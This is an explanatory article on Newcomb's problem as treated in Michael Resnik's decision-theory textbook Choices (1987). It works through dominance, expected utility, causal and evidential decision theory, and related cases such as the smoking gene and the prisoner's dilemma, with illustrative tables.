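# Newcomb's problem in Michael Resnik's textbook Choices (1987)

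## The textbook and the two rules of choice it teaches

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses. Someone must choose between taking only a closed box and taking both that box and a second one. A reliable predictor has already chosen the contents of the closed box based on its forecast of that choice. Philosophers have disagreed about the answer since the puzzle was first published in 1969. Michael Resnik's *Choices* (1987), a 221-page textbook from the University of Minnesota Press, covers it as "the Predictor paradox".

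Resnik taught philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and is best known for his work on the philosophy of mathematics. In *Choices*, he set out to write a broad but rigorous introduction, with particular attention to points of philosophical and logical interest. Readers need only elementary logic and school algebra. Resnik warns in the preface that many philosophical questions remain open, and the Predictor paradox is one of them. *The Significance Of Decision Theory* (Lacey 1990) is a review of the book in the journal *Behavior and Philosophy*.

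The book begins with a single person choosing with no idea how likely the possibilities are. It then brings in probability and utility (a measure of how much a person values an outcome), and ends with game theory and group decisions. Newcomb's problem comes in the chapter on utility, in sections 4-5 to 4-6b, after three older puzzles about expected utility, so students meet it as one more difficulty for the theory built up in the previous chapters. Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles in which many people's preferences fit no assignment of utilities. Daniel Ellsberg found that people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain. The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin-tossing game that has an infinite expected payoff, but that nobody would pay a fortune to play.

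The puzzle came from William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's, the Princeton scientist Martin Kruskal, and published an essay on it in 1969. By then most philosophers knew Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells. Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and the principle of dominance. Resnik's chapter presents the same conflict, so the two rules need careful explanation before the boxes are introduced.

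### Acts, states and outcomes

Resnik breaks a decision into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things the agent can do, states are the ways the world might be that matter to the decision, and an outcome is what results from one act together with one state. A decision table has a row for each act, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell. The states must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them is true.

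Drawing up the table is part of the reasoning, because two people who agree on every fact can divide the possibilities into different columns. They can then reach different choices even if they both apply the same rule for comparing the rows column by column.

The kind of decision depends on what the agent knows about the states in the table's columns. Under certainty, the agent knows which outcome each act will have. Under risk, the agent can assign probabilities to the states. Under ignorance, the agent has to use a rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as maximin, which selects the act whose worst outcome is least bad.

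None of these rules guarantees a good result, so Resnik distinguishes right decisions from rational ones. A decision is right if it turns out best given how the world is, and rational if the agent reasoned well from the information he had. Resnik illustrates this on page 12 with two men in the oil business, Baker and Smith, who each have to decide on a lease. An oilman with careful geological advice can still pay for a dry field, and one who acts on a whim can strike oil, in which case his decision was right but irrational.

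The distinction allows a rational decision to turn out badly, which perhaps excuses too much if someone's "rational" choices go badly every time. One dry well is little reason to doubt the method behind the purchase, but a long run of them is a reason to doubt it. Decision theorists study rational decisions because nobody can follow the advice "do whatever will turn out best" without knowing how things will turn out.

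### The dominance principle

One act dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Under the dominance principle, an agent rejects any act that another act dominates. To apply it, the agent only needs to rank the two acts' outcomes in each state, without knowing how likely each state is or how much better one outcome is than another.

The argument for choosing the dominant act is that one of the columns represents the actual state of the world, and whichever one it is, that act does no worse than the alternatives and may do better.

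Resnik shows how this reasoning can go wrong with the example of a country deciding whether to arm or disarm, where the states are war and peace (section 1-2a, pages 9 and 10).

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Destruction | Life as it is now |
| Disarm | Destruction | A better society, with the arms money free for other uses |

The two acts are equally bad if war comes, but disarming is better if peace lasts, so disarming dominates. The dominance principle therefore seems to settle a hard political question of the time.

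Both supporters and opponents of disarmament should be able to see that this argument is clearly flawed, because disarming may make war more likely. The comparison within each column is correct, but it ignores the possibility that the choice of row affects which column comes true. The same reasoning would imply that a student should never revise for an exam, because she will either pass or fail, and either way she would rather have had the evening off.

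Resnik therefore restricts the principle to cases where the acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. The disarmament case does not meet this condition, so the table above does not support either policy.

A different set of columns repairs the table. Suppose each state specifies what would happen under both acts:

| | War either way | War only if the country disarms | War only if it arms | Peace either way |
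|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Destruction | Life as it is now | Destruction | Life as it is now |
| Disarm | Destruction | Destruction | A better society | A better society |

Now neither act dominates. Arming is better in the second column, and disarming is better in the third and fourth. The country's choice does not determine which of these four states holds, so the restriction no longer rules out using the dominance principle, but the principle cannot be used to choose between the acts. People actually argued about how likely it is that weakness would invite an attack, or that an arms race would end in war, and the agent needs those probabilities to choose.

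### Expected value and conditional probability

When an agent can assign numerical values and probabilities to the outcomes, the standard rule is to maximize expected value. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the act with the highest total.

Often the probability of a state depends on the act. The agent then needs a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The usual notation is P(S | A), "the probability of S given A", and the definition is P(S and A) divided by P(A). For an act A and two states S₁ and S₂, the expected value is

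EV(A) = P(S₁ | A) × v(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × v(A, S₂)

where v(A, S₁) is the value of doing A when S₁ is the true state. Jeffrey's theory uses the same weighting. In the words of the *Preface to this edition*, it averages the payoffs by "degrees-of-belief of getting the payoff conditional on performing the act".

Resnik introduces the calculation in section 3-1 (pages 45 and 46) with the example of Sally Harding, who is choosing between a newer and an older car. The older car is more likely to give trouble, so each row of her table needs its own probabilities. The expected value is -$520 for the newer car and -$500 for the older one, with costs counted as negative, so Harding should buy the older car.

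The older car also dominates, since it is the cheaper of the two in every state. Even so, Resnik says that Harding should not use dominance here, because her choice of car affects the probabilities of the states. He is right to insist on this even though both rules pick the same car, as can be seen with other numbers. The table below is a made-up example, one of many that would produce his two totals.

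| | No trouble | Trouble | Chance of trouble | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer car | -$500 | -$700 | 10% | -$520 |
| Older car | -$400 | -$600 | 50% | -$500 |

The older car is $100 cheaper in both columns. If its chance of trouble rises from 50% to 70% and nothing else changes, its expected value becomes 0.3 × (-$400) + 0.7 × (-$600) = -$540, which is worse than the newer car's -$520. The older car still dominates, since the outcomes in both columns are the same as before. With these figures, the two rules agree only when the older car's chance of trouble happens to be below 60%, and above that they disagree.

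If the chance of trouble were the same for both cars, no luck would be involved. Call that chance p. The newer car would then cost $500 + $200p on average and the older car $400 + $200p, a difference of $100 whatever p is. The point holds in general. Suppose that act A dominates act B, and that every state has the same probability given A as given B. Then

EV(A) − EV(B) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S) × [v(A, S) − v(B, S)]

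No term in the sum is negative, because A is never worse than B. At least one term is positive if some state in which A does better has a probability above zero. In that case, A has the higher expected value. The two rules can conflict only when the probability of some state differs from one act to the other.

### From money to utility

Money works well enough as a measure of value for used cars, but it is a poor measure for larger stakes, because a second million dollars usually matters less to a person than the first, and it cannot measure the outcomes of war at all. In chapter 4 Resnik therefore replaces money with utility, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The agent's preferences among gambles determine the utilities. If someone is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20%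 chance of the worst, the sure outcome lies 80% of the way up the scale from worst to best. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Expected utility is the same sum as before, with utilities in place of dollars.

With utilities, an agent can at least state the problem in the disarmament table. Let destruction be 0, a better society 100 and life as it is now 80 (these numbers, too, are only an illustration). Suppose the chance of war is 10% if the country arms and 40% if it disarms. Arming then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 80 = 72, and disarming has 0.6 × 100 = 60. Arming has the higher expected utility, although disarming dominates it in the two-column table. With the chance of war under arms still at 10%, disarming does better only if it keeps the chance of war below 28%. Someone who thinks that arms races cause war will use different probabilities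 and may well get the opposite answer. The calculation doesn't settle which probabilities are right, but it does show that the disagreement should be about them.

In both examples, the restriction rules out dominance where it would mislead, and expected utility is used instead. But the word "affect" in the restriction has two readings. It might mean that the act has a causal influence on the state, or only that the state's conditional probability differs from act to act. The second condition can hold without the first. Anyone who sees a barometer falling should expect a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent one.

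Which reading we use makes no difference in the examples of disarmament and Harding's car. Disarming would help to bring on an attack, and buying the older car exposes Harding to its faults, so each act changes the probabilities causally. The reading does matter in the Predictor paradox, because the predictor filled the boxes before the choice.

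## The Predictor paradox as a conflict between dominance and expected utility

In Resnik's version of the problem (section 4-5, pages 109 to 112), a red box holds $1,000 and a blue box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the blue box alone or take both. The predictor has already put the million in the blue box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, including that the predictor is right 90% of the time.

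Here is Resnik's table 4-7, with the probability of each outcome given the act added in brackets:

| | Blue box empty | Blue box full |
|---|---|---|
| Take the blue box only | $0 (10%) | $1,000,000 (90%) |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 (90%) | $1,001,000 (10%) |

If utility is measured in dollars, taking only the blue box has an expected utility of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both boxes has an expected utility of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. Taking only the blue box therefore maximizes expected utility. But taking both boxes is the dominant choice, because it yields $1,000 more whether the blue box is empty or full.

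### How accurate the predictor has to be

Resnik's first exercise concerns how accurate the predictor must be for taking only the blue box to have the higher expected value. If the predictor's accuracy is r, the blue box alone is worth r × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000. The first is larger when 2,000,000r exceeds 1,001,000, or r exceeds 0.5005. A predictor that tosses a coin isn't quite accurate enough, since both boxes are then worth $501,000 and the blue box $500,000. An accuracy of 50.1% is enough.

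The statistician Radford Neal derives the same threshold in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He also points out that Nozick expected opinions to divide only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken. At 0.6, taking only the blue box has an expected value of $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both, which gives people a reason to take one. The threshold isn't very sensitive to the value of money. If a million dollars were worth only ten times as much to you as a thousand, an accuracy above 0.55 would be enough to favor taking one box.

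All of these sums assume that the predictor is equally good with both kinds of people. More generally, let a be the probability that the blue box is full given that you take it alone, and b the probability that it is full given that you take both. The blue box alone has the higher expected value when

(a − b) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

so a has to exceed b by more than one in a thousand. In Resnik's example a is 0.9 and b is 0.1.

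Being right 90% of the time doesn't guarantee those two figures. Suppose 90 people in every 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts "both" for everyone. It is right 90% of the time, but the blue box is always empty, so a and b are both zero and anyone who takes only the blue box gets nothing. Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975. As Neal summarizes it, Levi took a reliable predictor to be one that is usually right overall, and concluded that the problem as stated has no determinate solution, because calculating expected utility requires the predictor's accuracy for each kind of chooser separately. Neal answers that it is natural to require high accuracy for both kinds, since the story is about the predictor's skill and not about how many people choose each way. That seems the better way to read Resnik too, since his $900,000 and $101,000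 depend on it. But it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the sentence about 90% alone.

In *Newcomb's Problem, Dominance and Expected Utility* (1978), Doris Olin describes a predictor that has been right about every previous player, so you are almost certain it is right about you. This record rules out a lazy predictor, one that always makes the same prediction, if some earlier players took one box and others took both. If they all took both, the record is no evidence about what happens to someone who takes one.

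The probabilities must also take account of everything you know. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle with 99% accuracy asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she can tell from her classmates' scoffing that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the closed box is empty before she decides. For her, a and b are both close to zero despite the oracle's accuracy, and she should take both boxes under either rule.

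### The argument for taking both boxes

Set out step by step, the dominance argument goes like this:

1. The predictor has already either put the million in the blue box or left it out.
2. Nothing you do now can change which of these it did.
3. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.
4. If it isn't there, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 instead of nothing.
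5. When one act does better than another in every state, and the choice between them doesn't affect the states, you should reject the worse act.
6. So you should take both boxes.

The first step is part of the story, and the third and fourth are subtraction. The second would fail if causes could work backwards in time, a possibility Nozick explicitly set aside. The argument doesn't use the predictor's accuracy, so it applies equally at 90%, 99.99% or any other figure. Anyone who rejects the argument has to dispute the fifth step.

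According to Neal, people on both sides of the debate widely agree that if both boxes were transparent, you should take both, whatever you saw. So a person who takes only the blue box in the original problem would take both boxes if she saw the million, and would also take both if she saw that the blue box was empty, yet she leaves $1,000 behind when she can't see inside. She can reply that her choice is evidence about whether the million is there before she looks, but not after.

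Resnik sharpens the dilemma with friends who took both boxes and stayed poor. This is the usual result, since 90 of every 100 people who take both get only $1,000. But each of those 90 faced an empty blue box, so taking both was that person's best choice. By Resnik's distinction between right and rational decisions, the poor friends decided rightly, while a person who took only the blue box and found a million in it decided wrongly, because she could have had $1,000 more. This verdict is odd, since people who take only the blue box average almost nine times as much money as people who take both. The friends also can't blame bad luck, as an oilman can after one dry well, because nine in ten of the people who reason as they did end up the same way.

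### Two meanings of "affect"

At the end of the chapter (page 119), after discussing causal decision theory, Resnik considers the charge that decision theory contradicts itself. Whether it does depends on how we read "affect" in step five.

On the first reading, the restriction requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, so that each state has the same probability whichever act you choose. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision* call this the evidentialist requirement. Table 4-7 doesn't meet it, because the blue box is full with probability 0.9 given one act and 0.1 given the other. Dominance therefore doesn't apply, and the only remaining rule is expected utility, by which you should take the blue box. No contradiction arises here or in any other case, because the restriction excludes every case in which the two rules can conflict. Dominance then becomes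 a shortcut that saves some multiplication but never gives a result that expected utility wouldn't.

If the restriction requires only causal independence, the decision table satisfies it. The predictor either put a million dollars in the blue box or left it empty before you chose, so taking the red box as well can't change what the blue one contains. You should then take both boxes by dominance but only the blue box by expected utility. You can't follow a theory that requires you to obey both rules.

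Resnik's wording fits both readings, because his restriction is about the probabilities of the states, and "probability" is as ambiguous here as "affect". If it means the chance that the box is full, that chance has been either 0 or 1 since the predictor left, and your choice doesn't change it. If it means how confident you should be that the box is full, your choice makes a very large difference.

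Nozick had already separated the two readings in 1969. He considered limiting dominance to cases where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which would have removed the conflict. He rejected this limit because of examples in which a person's choice is a sign of an inherited condition but has no influence on it. He argued that the dominant act is rational in such cases even though the conditional probabilities count against it. He also favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though with less confidence. Resnik's presentation is easier to follow than Nozick's, but it leaves students to discover that the conflict depends on one reading of a word.

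Someone might hope to escape by drawing up the table differently. In a note to his 1969 essay, Nozick describes the states by whether the predictor is correct. The table then looks like this:

| | Prediction correct (90%) | Prediction mistaken (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the blue box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates now, and the expected values are still $900,000 and $101,000. These states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which meets the evidentialist requirement, but they are not causally independent. If the predictor has forecast "blue only", you make the forecast correct by taking one box and mistaken by taking two. In the original table, the states were causally but not probabilistically independent of the acts. The new table therefore does not settle the disagreement, because people who differ over the word "affect"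 will also differ over which table is the right one.

Another reply to the charge that decision theory contradicts itself is that its two recommendations address different problems. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue this in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010). They represent the situation with Bayes nets, diagrams that show which quantities depend on which, and argue that each recommendation assumes a different net relating your choice to the prediction. If they are right, decision theory gives two answers because the story describes two games, which is not a contradiction.

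Neal objects that one of their two games makes the prediction probabilistically independent of the choice, which removes the predictor's skill, so the game no longer represents Newcomb's problem. This looks like a good objection, because a person who takes both boxes can accept that the predictor is right 90% of the time. None of the six steps above requires her to deny it. She denies only that the correlation is a reason to leave the $1,000. The charge of contradiction therefore holds if the restriction is causal and expected utility uses ordinary conditional probabilities. A decision theorist can avoid the contradiction by rejecting either condition, and causal decision theorists reject the second.

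### The Calvinist and the smoker

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the essential feature of the problem is only that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does nothing to bring about. This can happen without any predictor, so the problem is worth considering even though a near-infallible predictor may seem fanciful.

One of Resnik's examples is a Calvinist who believes that God decided long ago who will be saved. Nothing she does can change that decision, but she also believes that the people God has chosen generally lead virtuous lives. She would enjoy a little sin, and she would be better off sinning whether she is saved or damned, so the dominance principle favors sinning. Yet sinning would be evidence that she is damned, and heaven is worth so much to her that even a small drop in its probability outweighs the enjoyment.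 The expected utility principle therefore favors living virtuously.

In the smoking case, a gene takes the place of God. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a gene is a common cause of cancer and a tendency to smoke. For illustration, suppose that 110 of 1,000 people carry the gene, and that all the carriers and nobody else get cancer. If 80 of the carriers smoke, as do 320 of the other 890 people, then 80 of the 400 smokers (20%) get cancer, compared with 30 of the 600 non-smokers (5%). Let life without cancer be worth 100, life with it 0, and the pleasure of smoking 5.

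| | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer given the act | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 5 | 105 | 20% | 85 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | 100 | 5% | 95 |

Smoking dominates because its utility is 5 higher in each column, but not smoking has the higher expected utility. Yet if all 400 smokers quit tomorrow, 110 people would still get cancer, and the 400 would have lost a pleasure without preventing any cases.

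Many people who would take only the blue box feel that it would be silly to give up smoking in this example. The two tables have the same structure, so these people need to explain the difference. They may be responding to the predictor's accuracy. At 90% or more, the choice seems almost to control the money, while a gap between 20% and 5% doesn't give that impression. This may explain the feeling, but it can't justify it on expected-utility grounds, because the smaller gap is already large enough to favor giving up smoking.

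Philosophers also disagree about whether such cases ever arise in real life. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls realistic versions plentiful. José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes, argues that none of the proposed real-life examples is a true Newcomb problem, and challenges anyone who disagrees to describe one fully and explain how a rational person could have the necessary conditional probabilities. Neal responds with a predictor that sorts people into categories and bases its predictions on how others in the same category have chosen. It would require only current technology, a lot of money and what Neal calls "flexible ethical principles".

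### The prisoner's dilemma

Resnik returns to the conflict in his chapter on game theory (section 5-4d, pages 150 and 151). In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two prisoners in separate cells, and each must decide whether to confess without knowing what the other will do. Resnik's expected utilities are −9.1 for confessing and −4.3 for not confessing. The following prison terms, counted as negative utilities, give those totals if there is a 90% chance that the other prisoner does the same as you:

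| | Other confesses | Other doesn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | −10 | −1 |
| You don't confess | −25 | −2 |

The expected utility of confessing is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−1) = −9.1, and that of not confessing is 0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × (−2) = −4.3. Keeping quiet therefore has the higher expected utility, although confessing dominates. This holds only if the chance that both prisoners make the same choice is above 75%. That threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in the case of the boxes, because a prisoner who keeps quiet while the other confesses serves 15 more years than if both had confessed.

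The prisoner's dilemma closely resembles Newcomb's problem. Confessing corresponds to taking both boxes, and the other prisoner's confession corresponds to an empty blue box. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis with observing that two prisoners who are psychological twins, and know it, each face a Newcomb problem. Your silence is then good evidence that your twin is silent too, but it can't cause your twin's silence. Neal thinks the dilemma is closer to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, a simpler variant he devised to connect the puzzle with everyday causal judgments. He concludes that the prisoners should confess, just as people offered the boxes should take both, but only on the assumptions that theorists commonly make about the dilemma. He says these assumptions rule out most people's actual motives.

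Ordinary likeness is not enough to make the two problems the same. Two burglars may have the same age, upbringing and criminal record and still behave differently under questioning. Suppose you know your partner well and are 95% sure that he will keep quiet, because he has never talked before, and that your own choice would hardly change your mind about this. Confessing then has an expected utility of −1.45 and keeping quiet −3.15, so dominance and expected utility both recommend confessing, and there is no paradox. However alike you and your partner are, you face a Newcomb problem only if your choice still gives you enough evidence about his after you have taken account of everything else you know. The smoker's case is open to the same doubt, since she may notice a craving and draw her conclusions about the gene before she decides whether to light a cigarette.

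## Causal decision theory and the evidential replies

Resnik introduces causal decision theory in section 4-6 (pages 112 to 115) with the example of a thermometer. Its reading is closely correlated with the temperature of a room, but nobody would try to warm a cold room by holding a match under the thermometer. Causal decision theorists think that, similarly, taking only the blue box is a sign that the million is in it but doesn't cause the million to be there.

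On this view, the blue box has some probability p of being full, whatever you are about to do. You may not know what p is, but you do know that it is the same for both acts. Resnik's table 4-8 therefore has the same unknown probability in both rows:

| | Blue box empty | Blue box full |
|---|---|---|
| Take the blue box only | $0 (1 − p) | $1,000,000 (p) |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 (1 − p) | $1,001,000 (p) |

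The blue box alone is worth $1,000,000p. Both boxes are worth $1,000 × (1 − p) + $1,001,000p, or $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so expected utility now agrees with dominance.

If p is 0.9, the blue box alone is worth $900,000 and both boxes are worth $901,000. If p is 0.1, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. Table 4-7 compares the $900,000 from the first case with the $101,000 from the second. Evidential decision theorists think this is the right comparison, because your choice is evidence about which case you are in. Causal decision theorists object that you are already in one case and can't move to the other. Both sides maximize expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it.

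### Causal conditional probability

Causal decision theorists use what Resnik calls "causal conditional probability", the propensity of an act to produce or prevent a state. It reflects only the act's effect on the state, whereas an ordinary conditional probability can also be high because the act and the state have a common cause.

An agent also has to allow for circumstances that she doesn't know and can't influence, so the calculation has two layers of states. She first lists the states that her act can't influence and gives each its plain probability. Within each of those, she lists the states that her act can influence and weights them by their causal conditional probabilities. If K stands for a state beyond her influence and S for a state within it, then

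EU(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × [the sum, over all S, of P(S | K and A) × u(A, K, S)]

where u is the utility of the outcome.

Resnik's first exercise is about whether to treat a patient with penicillin. The answer is 0.594 for treating and 0.475 for not treating. The figures below are made up to give those totals. Recovery has a utility of 1 and failure to recover has a utility of 0, and the patient has a 10% chance of being allergic to the drug.

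| | Recovery if allergic (10%) | Recovery if not allergic (90%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 18% | 64% | 0.594 |
| Don't give penicillin | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0.475 |

The doctor can't influence whether the patient is allergic, so she uses a 10% chance that he is and a 90% chance that he isn't in both rows. She can influence his recovery, so those chances differ between rows. Treating him is worth 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.594. An allergic patient is better off without the drug, so neither act dominates. Causal decision theory can therefore settle cases that the dominance principle can't.

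Evidential decision theory gives the same totals here, because the doctor's choice is not evidence about the allergy. The two theories disagree only when your choice is evidence about a state you cannot influence, as it is in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, the contents of the blue box belong to the first layer of the formula and the second is empty, so the formula reduces to table 4-8.

The formula also handles the redrawn table, whose states are a correct and a mistaken prediction. Your choice can influence whether the prediction is correct. If the blue box is full with probability p, the causal conditional probability of a correct prediction is p if you take only that box and 1 − p if you take both, so the totals match those in table 4-8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this property partition invariance and considers it vital, because without it an agent could change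 which act is best by redrawing the columns.

Other causal decision theorists define the probabilities differently. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, use the probability of a conditional of the form "if I were to do A, then S would be true". A blue box that is full now would still be full if you took both boxes, so the probability of "if I took both, the blue box would be full" is again p.

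This works less well for chance events. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false and get probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero, the same as keeping your money. Resnik's propensities avoid this absurd result, because a fair coin has a propensity of one half to land heads even if there is no fact about how it would land.

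David Lewis proposed averaging over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. These accounts can give chances instead of definite results. The philosopher Brian Skyrms's version is the closest to Resnik's, with the same two layers of states. Gallow proves that the definitions give the same totals under certain assumptions, mainly that there is always a fact about what would happen and that the agent has no inside information about how chance events will turn out. All the definitions favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

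### Hume's objection

These definitions are of no use to an agent who can't tell causes from signs. One objection in section 4-6a (pages 115 to 118) comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that we observe only regularities. We repeatedly observe heat following flames, but we never observe the flames producing the heat. If we can observe only correlations, the distinction between producing a state and merely indicating it seems to have no basis.

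One answer is that correlations can reveal the difference. In the smoking case, the correlation between smoking and cancer disappears when carriers of the gene and non-carriers are counted separately. All the carriers get cancer, whether they smoke or not, and nobody else does. Someone who believes only in regularities can also do this counting.

Nancy Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) starts from a letter in which TIAA, an insurer of college teachers, told her that its policyholders live longer on average than other companies' customers, but that buying a policy wouldn't lengthen her life. She argues that a strategy is effective only if it makes the goal more probable when the other causes of the goal are held fixed.

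Her example is a population in which smoking causes heart disease, but smokers are much more likely to exercise, which prevents it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose half the people smoke, and 90% of smokers exercise but only 10% of non-smokers do.

| Chance of heart disease | Exercisers | Non-exercisers | Overall | Overall if half of each row exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 10% | 40% | 13% | 25% |
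| Non-smokers | 5% | 30% | 27.5% | 17.5% |

In this example, smoking increases heart disease among both exercisers and non-exercisers, yet smokers have less heart disease overall. Cartwright's measure uses the proportion of exercisers in the whole population, one half, for both smokers and nonsmokers, and so reflects the actual harm of smoking. This is the same step as putting a single p in both rows of table 4-8. Cartwright notes that her formula has the same structure as Skyrms's solution to Newcomb's problem.

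Statisticians call this kind of distortion confounding, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) treats the smoking gene as a standard example. Sjölander defines evidential decision theory as judging smoking by the average utility of people who actually smoke, and causal decision theory as judging it by the average if an outside intervention made everyone smoke. With the earlier figures for the smoking gene, 11% of people would get cancer whether everyone smoked or nobody did. The average utility would be 94 if everyone smoked and 89 if nobody did, although actual smokers average 85 and actual non-smokers 95.

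Hume's followers have trouble deciding what to hold fixed. Any correlation can be reversed by splitting the population by a third factor that correlates with the other two in the right way. Cartwright's real example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which rejected a larger share of women than of men. Most of its 85 departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants. This seems to clear the university of discrimination. Nobody would have accepted that defense if the difference had disappeared only after sorting applicants by roller-skating ability, because people already know that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and that roller-skating doesn't.

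Holding fixed a step between a cause and its effect is also a mistake. If smoking caused cancer entirely by leaving tar in the lungs, smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar would have the same risk. The correlation would vanish, as it does when the gene is held fixed, and smoking would look harmless. A Humean can tell these two cases apart by timing, since the gene comes before the smoking and the tar comes after it, but timing doesn't help with the roller-skating. Cartwright concludes that causal laws exist over and above correlations, because without them nothing would determine the right groups to compare.

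Hoefer's *Humean Effective Strategies* (2003) rejects this conclusion, arguing that mechanisms can explain why some strategies work, without basic causal laws. Causal decision theory doesn't depend on who is right. A Humean who can explain why buying insurance is a poor way to lengthen one's life already has the distinction the theory needs, and failing to explain it would be a much bigger problem for the Humean than losing the argument over Newcomb's problem.

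### Choosing the better news

An evidential decision theorist can also accept that causes exist but deny that they matter here. On this view, choosing means picking which of several items of news will be true. "I took only the blue box" is much better news than "I took both boxes", and you are free to make either one true, so you should pick the better one. You needn't believe that you are influencing the predictor.

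Causal decision theorists call this "managing the news", as Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. They complain that it favors acts that bring good news even when those acts leave the world worse than the alternatives would. For example, someone who has found a lump might reason that people who see a doctor are more often ill than people who don't, and stay home because "I went to the doctor" would be bad news. Staying home wouldn't make her healthier, and it might keep her from getting treatment.

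The example isn't quite fair to evidential decision theory, because she already knows about the lump. Among people with a lump like hers, those who see a doctor may be no more likely to be ill. Once she takes the lump into account, the visit is no longer bad news. Ellery Eells argued that the same is true of the smoker and of the person choosing between the boxes.

### Eells's self-knowing agent

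Eells wanted to keep ordinary conditional probabilities and still recommend taking both boxes. He needs to assume that the agent acts on her beliefs and desires, that she knows what they are, and that any common cause of her act and the state influences the act only through them. It follows that when she decides, she already has all the evidence about the common cause that her act could give her.

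For instance, suppose the smoking gene works by producing a craving. Of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 500 feel it, including 100 of the 110 carriers. Four fifths of the people with the craving smoke, whether or not they carry the gene, and nobody else does. That makes 400 smokers, of whom 80 are carriers, as before. But a woman who notices the craving has a 20% chance of cancer whether she smokes (80 in 400) or not (20 in 100). With the earlier utilities, smoking is worth 85 to her and not smoking 80, so evidential decision theory now favors smoking too.

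In Newcomb's problem, the predictor relied on the same beliefs and desires that lead to your choice. Once you know them, the blue box is just as likely to be full given either act, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

Resnik objects that Eells still relies on causal beliefs. The woman has to believe that the gene influences her smoking only through a craving she can notice, which is a causal belief. Eells could reply that causation enters only into the agent's opinions, not the decision rule, which remains a simple average. This does make the theory simpler, but it doesn't help anyone who turned to evidential decision theory because of Hume's doubts about causation.

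The premises are also demanding. Lewis pointed out that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and a theory of rational choice should guide them too. Paul Horwich objected that even an agent who does know them may not know how they produce her choice, so she can still learn something from choosing. The predictor might have studied how her beliefs and desires produce her choice. Also, if they completely determine what she does, the other act has probability zero, and calculating a probability conditional on it would mean dividing by zero.

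In 1984, Eells had developed a version in which the agent revises her probabilities as she deliberates, to deal with objections like Horwich's. Jordan Howard Sobel examined it in 1994, seven years after Resnik's textbook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that it doesn't make the two theories agree in every problem where an act is evidence about the state, and that even when evidential decision theory gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reasons. The smoker's case illustrates the second objection. On Eells's account, she may smoke because she has already learned the bad news from her craving. If she hadn't noticed the craving, she should have abstained, although smoking would have been just as harmless.

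Eells and Jeffrey both defended Jeffrey's formula but wanted to take both boxes. According to the *Preface to this edition*, Jeffrey thought causal decision theory gave the right answer.

### Two kinds of rationality

Resnik reports a suggestion (section 4-6b, page 119) that there may be two kinds of rationality, with each theory right about one. This would explain why neither side can persuade the other. But a person facing the boxes must still take either one or both, and the suggestion doesn't settle which.

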